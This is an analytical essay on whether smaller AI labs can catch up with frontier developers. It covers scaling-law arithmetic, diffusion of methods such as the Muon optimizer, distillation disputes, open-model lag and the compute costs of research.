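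Gundlach and colleagues base their argument on this kind of diminishing return. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a frontier developer, whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. For both developers, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold.

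They use a version of the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155).

After t years, the gap in loss is therefore

1070 · [(3.92^t · 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14^t · 10²⁰)^(−0.155)].

The gap in loss between the large and small developers widens at first because the large developer's loss falls faster. But the gap can never exceed the small developer's reducible loss, which is also shrinking towards zero.

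| Years since both spent $1,000 | Frontier developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

After fifteen years, the frontier developer spends about 200 million times as much as the meek one, but its loss is only 0.03 lower. If developers eventually slow their spending, the gap in loss will be even smaller.

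The timing of the gap's peak depends heavily on the slope of the scaling law. With the slope of 0.093 from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gap peaks after about five and a half years instead of three. With the slope of 0.057 from OpenAI's earlier scaling law, it peaks after nine or ten years.

The model also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast for everyone, which Gundlach's later work on scale dependence gives reason to doubt. Suppose the meek developer's algorithms improve by only 1.4-fold a year, while the frontier developer's still improve by 2.8-fold. The gap after ten years is then about 0.29 instead of 0.09. It still closes eventually if the meek developer keeps improving at a steady rate, but the company may not be able to stay in business that long.

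Even a small gap in loss may be noticeable. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The amount is about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, or 13 tokens when the gap peaks and about 80 after fifteen years. Even 80 tokens is shorter than a typical paragraph, though a real reader would need much more text.

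### Evidence from released models

Data on released models gives some support to the argument. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use. The cheap models were catching up quickly. But when they compared small models with the best overall, using parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen slightly.

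The price comparison is good news for users but weak evidence that small developers benefit. A large company can train an expensive model, distil it into a small one and sell access cheaply. Cheap models can therefore catch up even if no developer with a small training budget does.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation that splits each model's MMLU-Pro score into the effects of training compute, release date, developer and factors specific to the model. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Shared algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold over the period.

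Better methods mattered more below the frontier than at it. The least compute needed to score 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among ten major developers and almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers. Better methods had a strong "access effect", as Pilz and colleagues call it, while the best models improved mostly because their developers bought more compute.

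The 8,000-fold figure probably exaggerates what a small lab could do on its own. It comes from the one model that passed the threshold with the least compute, which favours models that learned from a stronger model's outputs or trained closely for the test. The study also can't show whether algorithms help large developers more, because its equation assumes that progress over time multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. And OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, the frontier model in the final period, so the figure for compute's share at the frontier is partly based on an estimate.

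### Loss, useful capability and market share

The three researchers behind the "meek models" argument later helped narrow it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that convergence depends on how people measure and value performance. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100%, the meek developer must catch up in the long run. On a measure without a limit, it generally catches up only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. The benchmark-based capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues rises with log C, so on that scale the frontier developer's lead would keep growing.

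Two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task has n steps and a model fails at each step with probability ε. If failures are independent, the model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Suppose also that both developers improve a hundredfold, and that the large developer's failure rate is always half the small developer's.

| Model | Failures per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
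|---|---|---|---|
| Meek, early | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Frontier, early | 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 steps |
| Meek, later | 0.01% | 99.90% | 6,931 steps |
| Frontier, later | 0.005% | 99.95% | 13,863 steps |

The gap shrinks from 4.7 percentage points to 0.05 on the 10-step task, but grows from 69 steps to more than 6,900 when measured in task length. A programmer who checks an agent's work every few steps would soon stop caring which model to use, while one who wants an agent to work on a project for months would still pay for the better one. However, Fogelson and colleagues estimate, using the Chinchilla slope, that halving the failure rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

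Chess shows that a technology can keep improving after it is already good enough for a particular purpose. The strongest engines may keep getting stronger for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Only someone who wants to beat other engines, rather than people, needs a bigger computer.

In direct competition, a tiny lead can be worth a lot. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer can win every time, even as its margin approaches zero. Pilz and colleagues point to financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can capture most of the profit, and to law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument.

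Market share can also outlast a lead in performance. A company that was first with a capability may have built it into products that customers find hard to leave, or used its early profits to cut costs. Pilz and colleagues mention Google putting its chatbot into its search engine and office software. A small lab might then match the incumbent's model without winning many of its customers. But a better model won't necessarily win customers either if most already have one that is good enough for their work.

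That last possibility could change the compute gap itself. An incumbent can keep multiplying its training budget only if better models bring in enough revenue to pay for it. Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue has grown fast enough so far. If revenue stopped keeping up, large developers would have to slow their spending, and smaller ones could start to catch up in compute as well as in loss.

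## How quickly can other developers copy an improvement?

A developer who finds an efficiency gain benefits from it exclusively only until rivals adopt it. Developers often adopt published methods within a year. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, match the best closed models after roughly four to eight months. It is much harder to estimate how long unpublished methods stay secret, because outsiders usually don't learn of them until they become public.

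### What leaves the lab and what stays

| Route | What the copier gets | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | The idea and selected results | Failed attempts, exact settings and training data |
| Open weights | The finished model and its exact architecture | Training data and most of the training process |
| Open code | A working version of the method | The data, and the experiments behind the method |
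| Staff moves | Know-how, including what didn't work | Code, datasets and anything found after the person left |
| Distillation | The model's behaviour on the questions the copier asks | Weights, architecture and training methods |

Developers can sometimes copy an improvement from a limited public description. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and some used much less compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that.

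A developer who copies a method may not get the same gain. Most of the Transformer changes that Narang and colleagues retested in a new codebase gave no useful improvement. The developer also has to train a new model, which Ho suggests might take three months, while rivals keep improving.

Large developers also benefit from staff moves, papers and open models. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction, and the leading labs pay more. Ho puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If a method helps all developers equally, one with ten times the compute of another keeps that tenfold advantage.

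Distillation is different, because it mostly helps whoever is behind. In the original form of the technique, a small model learns from the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next token. A company's rivals usually can't see those, so they send its model a large number of questions and train on the written answers. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output:

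| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but scored about a third lower than R1 on the other two tests. Ho calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, compared with the trillions used in a pre-training run.

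Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, and a developer can withhold its strongest model from the public.

### Muon, from a contest to Kimi K2

The Muon optimizer, an open method, first appeared in late 2024 in the third record of the NanoGPT speedrun, and within a year other developers had used it to train far larger models. According to METR, two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, adopted it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which they released in July and August 2025. Epoch AI puts the models' training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁴ and 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

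Most of a Transformer's parameters are in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. AdamW adjusts every entry of a matrix separately. Muon treats the adjustment as a whole. Any matrix M can be written as

M = U S Vᵀ,

where U and V contain directions and S says how strongly M stretches along each of them. The raw adjustment is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon replaces it with approximately U Vᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal, so the model also learns from the weak directions.

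Computing U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, something chips do very fast. In its simplest form, after M has been scaled down, each step replaces X with

1.5 X − 0.5 X Xᵀ X.

This changes a strength of s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, while a strength of 1 stays at 1. Muon uses a longer formula that gets close to 1 in fewer steps.

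The size of the gain in larger models is disputed. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon matched AdamW with about half the compute, in tests on models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues, who tuned AdamW more carefully, found only a 1.1-fold gain at 1.2 billion parameters. If the gain for Kimi K2 was between these two figures, Muon saved Moonshot between 0.3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on that run. Measuring the saving directly would require training Kimi K2 again with AdamW.

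Moonshot adapted the contest code by adding weight decay, which gradually shrinks large parameters, and rescaling the updates to suit matrices of different shapes. But it got the central idea for free, as did Z.ai and as could any other developer, including the largest American labs. The discoverer of an open method has no exclusive use of it, and in this case the biggest savings in compute went to companies that had no part in the discovery.

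### Scher's estimate of catch-up

Tracking how much compute it takes to match an existing capability shows how fast all these routes work together. In a December 2025 analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher found that this compute fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he listed the models that reached it and kept only those trained with less compute than every earlier model on the list. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time.

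| Score to match | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |

The median across all the scores is 16-fold. The 60-fold figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, with weights that Scher chose by judgement. Dropping the last row, which covers seven months, while keeping his other weights lowers the average to about 25-fold.

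These catch-up rates are much higher than the several-fold a year in most other studies, partly because those studies measure progress at the frontier, which is how much more compute last year's methods would have needed to produce this year's best model. A developer who is catching up can distil from an existing model and knows which approach works, advantages that the first developer to build such a model doesn't have.

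Scher deliberately includes distilled models in his catch-up rate because developers who are behind can learn from existing models. That makes sense for predicting how fast a capability will spread. But, as with DistilBERT, the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so the rate is a poor measure of how fast methods are improving.

The way the method selects models can also inflate the result. It keeps only the model with the lowest estimated compute at each point, so it tends to pick models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. An early version gave about 200-fold a year because a couple of the compute figures were wrong. The result can also be inflated when the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first to reach a score of 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less estimated compute, a drop too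 large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

One reader suspected that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, explained most of the result. Scher removed both and got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average, and the reader withdrew the claim. Another problem is that developers may have trained newer models more closely for the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which the training figures leave out. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

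If algorithmic efficiency improves 16-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of its rival's training compute can match the rival's current model in about ten months. At 60-fold a year, the lab would need just under seven months, and at 3-fold, more than two years.

### How far behind are open models?

In the most recent general measurement, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag closed models by four months. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better, meaning that none had won in more than 95% of statistical resamples. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models don't seem to be catching up.

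Newer measurements cover narrower skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute had done a similar comparison in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4, on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on.

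| Date in 2026 | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Many public benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| August | UK institute, reported by Semafor | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | Barry | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

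Four months is probably too low. Epoch AI itself warns that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight, close to CAISI's result. But the same post notes that some companies host open models badly, which can make the models look worse than they are. All of these figures compare released models, and closed labs may be holding back stronger ones.

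A single estimate of the lag also hides large differences between skills, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5, released only in June, in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at attacking software. Given 41 known flaws in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

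Large companies such as Alibaba and Google also release open-weight models, so these lags don't directly measure how far behind a small lab would be.

### Do developers have a "secret sauce"?

If leading labs had important methods that nobody could copy, their models should keep scoring higher than others trained with the same compute at the same time. Mertens and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 809 models. In full, their equation is

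logit(score) = constant + β · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score). The period effect captures progress that everyone shares, and the developer effect is the "secret sauce". Dividing either one by β converts it into compute. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282 and β is 0.789, so its advantage over small developers is 10^(0.282/0.789), or about 2.3-fold.

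Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Developer effects explain 14 to 18%, and more in some narrower groups of models. Shared progress explains only 3 to 10%, partly because models released at around the same time all benefit from it. Differences between individual models that none of these factors explain account for 47%.

Firm-specific techniques account for little of the improvement at the frontier. The best score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 on the logit scale. More compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and firm-specific techniques 0.3. The actual increase was smaller than the sum of these because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Firm-specific techniques matter much more among small models, where they contributed about as much as shared progress to cutting the compute needed for a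 modest score.

Developer effects include good datasets and "teacher models" as well as secret techniques. Microsoft has one of the largest effects, at about 60-fold. Its small Phi models are a well-known case of training on synthetic data, so some of Microsoft's advantage may come from capabilities that a stronger model already had.

The estimates are also weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the labs people most want to know about. By the same conversion, their advantages over small developers are roughly 9- to 13-fold, but none is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. The compute figures for these labs are often outsiders' guesses, and the data exclude reasoning models, so the labs could still have a large secret advantage.

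Efficiency also varies a lot within companies. After allowing for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Some of these models do badly on a general test because they are specialized. Even so, the spread suggests that companies don't each have one superior recipe that they apply to every model.

### Can rivals copy data but not training tricks?

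In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that trailing developers are only about four months behind because progress comes mainly from data. He says anyone with access to a model can distil its data, but outsiders can't distil training tricks, settings or small changes to the architecture. If tricks drove most of the progress, he reasons, trailing developers would find it harder to catch up.

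We'd expect other developers to catch up quickly if data were the main driver of efficiency gains, but also if good tricks soon became public. The weak step in the argument for data is its assumption that tricks don't spread. Tricks can't leak through a model's answers, but researchers publish them, and the Muon optimizer went from a hobby contest to a trillion-parameter model in under a year. Reasoning training also spread quickly. Distillation helps, but Ho, citing Lambert, doubts that it is enough, because a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The labs that released reasoning models within months of o1 had to work out a training method.

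A better test is to compare how far laggards trail on skills that are easy to distil and on skills that are hard to distil. American companies put safeguards on their public models that limit help with hacking, so a rival can collect plenty of website code from them but few working attacks. If distillation explains most of the catching up, laggards should be further behind on attacks than on website code. Kimi K3 fits this prediction well, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for its weakness.

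The wider evidence is less clear. Open models trail by six to seven months in computer security and four months in general, but the general lag rises to six months on the stricter test. Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking skills. The data from Mertens and colleagues are not enough to tell, because their developer effects combine data with technique.

Patel is probably right that distillation shortens the lag, and there is separate evidence that better data produced a large share of recent gains. But how quickly other developers catch up doesn't show that data matters more than training methods.

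### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

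In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

China rejects the accusation. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors.

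Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and found Chinese organizations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Its sources disagreed about how much this distillation matters. An American official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

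The amounts of data involved support the second view, at least for pre-training. Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten billion tokens of distilled text would be at most 0.1% of that, so a company still has to build a strong base model by other means. In post-training, however, ten billion tokens is a lot, more than twice what it takes to distil R1. Ho says MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude.

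The same distinction helps with the argument over Kimi K3. The blogger ignacyrusz reports in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* that the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling the model from Claude Fable 5 but gave the public no proof. Moonshot replied that Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days, too short a time to train a leading model. That is a good argument against Moonshot having built the whole model from Fable 5's output, but it doesn't rule out a few weeks of fine-tuning on that output near the end of training, or distillation from earlier Claude models.

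American labs are now trying to detect and block distillation. White House adviser Michael Kratsios expects this to weaken models that depend on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the crackdown works and Chinese models fall further behind, that would be some evidence that distillation mattered. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. But the United States is also tightening limits on chips, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused a growing lag.

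## Do the costs of research favour small, well-funded labs or large incumbents?

A lab that only copies others stays behind them. To get ahead, it has to make its own discoveries, which takes skilled people, data, compute for experiments and, increasingly, research agents. Small, well-funded labs can afford to find many kinds of improvement, but incumbents can afford to test far more ideas at large scale and save more money with each one that works.

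A method that cuts training compute by 2% saves $200,000 on a $10 million run and $10 million on a $500 million run, but the research behind it costs the same either way. A developer with small training runs therefore has less reason to pay for small gains.

### How much compute does a discovery take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

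Many of the innovations were very cheap. The costs below assume H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed and rented for $2.95 an hour, the late-November price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the published experiments (FLOP) | Rough cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $80 |
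| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $200 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,300 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $220,000 |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | $320,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | $800,000 |

The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the peak speed of a single H100. The inventors' time cost far more than the compute. At $350,000 a year, roughly what junior researchers now earn at OpenAI and Anthropic, eight people working for three months would cost $700,000.

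About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations, because they only rearrange a calculation without changing its result, and a brief test is enough to check them. Some of these still need a lot of hardware at once. One method for splitting training across chips was tested on the equivalent of about 485 H100s, which would cost around $34,000 to rent for a day.

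But discoveries are getting more expensive. The compute used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding nine innovations that needed almost none. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on experiments must have risen too. All eight innovations from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2, and seven used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. If the trend continues, the median innovation will use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $2 million at today's prices. A well-funded lab could still afford that, and the compute used per innovation is growing more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs.

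These figures leave out failed ideas, which far outnumbered the clear successes in the Tencent retest. If one idea in ten works and all ideas cost about the same to test, each success really costs ten times as much as its own experiments. The figures also leave out many of the later, larger tests that persuaded developers to adopt a method. But researchers who had less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett points out that the totals are a lower limit on what researchers spent, but not on what they needed to spend.

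The catalogue covers only open models, so it leaves out what the leading closed labs spend on secret methods. It also gives extra weight to DeepSeek, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its model.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A lab with little compute could hire better people to design smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They describe research effort as

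F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is labour, and γ sets how much weight compute gets. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, a lab can replace compute with labour fairly easily. When it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other.

Suppose a lab has a tenth of its rival's research compute, and that compute and labour have equal weight. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, the lab can match its rival's research effort with about 2.5 times as many researchers. If σ is 0.5, its research effort can't exceed a fifth of its rival's, however many people it hires.

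Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab is spending its money efficiently, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage/price of compute) + constant.

When people become more expensive relative to chips, a lab uses more chips per person, and σ measures how strongly it does so. σ was 2.58, which means labour is a good substitute for compute.

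They then tried a different measure of K. As models grow, an experiment of a fixed size may become less informative, so what matters could be how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. They define this as

E = x · (research compute/training compute),

where x allows for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

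The results differ because the price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. Labs' growing spending on compute as a share of their research budgets therefore looks like substitution of compute for researchers under the first measure, but like a compute bottleneck under the second.

Neither estimate is strong. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the wages and chip types are guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Still, if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the largest models to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer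 so much.

### Ideas that have to be tested at scale

The second version of the model is less discouraging for small labs than it looks, because a lab that trains smaller models can also use smaller experiments. It may be able to run as many tests near the scale of its own largest models as an incumbent can run near the frontier. Liquid AI, for example, designs models for ordinary processors and doesn't need to know whether its ideas would work at 10²⁶ FLOP.

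Small labs are at a disadvantage when they want to find methods that work at the frontier. Suppose a new design has a compute-equivalent gain of (C/10²²)^0.1, where C is training compute in FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP the gain is 0.63, so the design looks worse than the old one. It breaks even at 10²² FLOP and doubles efficiency at 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that tests it only at 10²⁰ FLOP will probably reject it.

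A careful lab could also test the design at 10¹⁸ FLOP, find a gain of 0.40, and notice that the design improves with scale. But this works only if the trend is clear despite random variation and continues beyond the tested sizes, which the incumbent can check directly. HybridNorm passed the Tencent group's strict test at 1.2 billion parameters, but its training broke down at 3 billion.

In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Ho gives one reason compute may limit research. If most of the large gains depend on scale, as the MIT experiments suggest, researchers may struggle to find more without larger runs. But he thinks the evidence for this is shaky, and that automated researchers might find ways around the limit.

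Small labs have one advantage, which is that they lose less money when a gamble fails. Ho suggests in Epoch AI's essay on catching up that frontier labs may stick to proven methods because their training runs are expensive, while a shortage of compute pushes other labs towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it. He still expects the labs with the most compute to innovate faster. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, but they also employed many of the field's best researchers, so their record doesn't show how much compute contributed.

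### The price of an agent campaign

Small experiments have become cheap. The May campaign by Prime Intellect's agents used 14,000 H200-hours, which would cost about $96,000, or roughly $10 per training run, at the late-November price of $6.88 an hour reported by EconoTimes.

That price is very uncertain, and it had risen 14.7% in a week. Narahari (2026), writing for the cloud company Akash Network, found on-demand prices for the same chip of between $3.85 and $10.60 an hour, mostly in August. At those prices, 14,000 hours would cost between $54,000 and $148,000. H100s have the same processor with less memory, but a model with 124 million parameters doesn't need much. The same number of hours on H100s would cost $41,000 at $2.95 an hour. Prime Intellect itself used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

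The agents also processed 23.9 billion tokens, many of them repeated text that providers usually charge less for. Each dollar of the average price per million tokens would add about $24,000 to the bill.

Testing the result in a large model would cost far more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the chip time for two well-known training runs, priced here at the H100 rate:

| Work | Chip time | Cost at late-November prices |
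|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's campaign | 14,000 H200-hours | $96,000 |
| One run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | 2.79 million H800-hours | $8.2 million |
| One run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's | 30.84 million H100-hours | $91 million |

A single run at DeepSeek-V3's size would cost about 85 times as much as the whole campaign, and a fair comparison needs two runs, one with the new method and one without. Developers usually avoid this expense by testing at several intermediate sizes and then including the method in a model they were going to train anyway. A pair of runs at a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's compute would cost about $1.6 million.

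The campaign's best recipe took 2% fewer steps than the human record. If a new method cut the cost of a large run by the same percentage, it would save $160,000 on a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's and $1.8 million on one the size of Llama's. These savings would cover the cost of the two intermediate tests after one run of the larger model, but only after ten runs of the smaller one.

### What small labs spend

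A final training run accounts for only a small part of what a lab spends on developing a model. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that compute went to the final runs of released models and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

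| Company | Period | All R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs but about 41 times as much on everything else, including experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. It spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 24 times as much on everything else. So OpenAI's lead was wider in research than in final training, even though its figures are from an earlier period.

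A lab that can copy what works should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, although that calculation removes the models' final runs and not the research behind them. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't settle whether copying saves much research, but they suggest that labs that copy still need to do some of their own.

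These figures also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the computing is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware the company owns.

The gap has probably grown since. Epoch AI's spending data include a projection that Anthropic would spend $4.1 billion on training in 2025, more than 11 times the combined R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's data on who uses AI chips, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the cost of serving customers. That is roughly three times its 2025 budget.

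DeepSeek is the best evidence that the costs of research favour small labs. Its V3 model matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the chip time on inferior chips. Some of the difference reflects newer or known methods rather than secret ones, since Llama was released five months earlier and, unlike V3, did not use a mixture-of-experts design. But DeepSeek had developed several of the improvements itself. By Barnett's figures, the published experiments behind its five innovations used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same prices as before, that is about $1.1 million, compared with $8.2 million for the final run.

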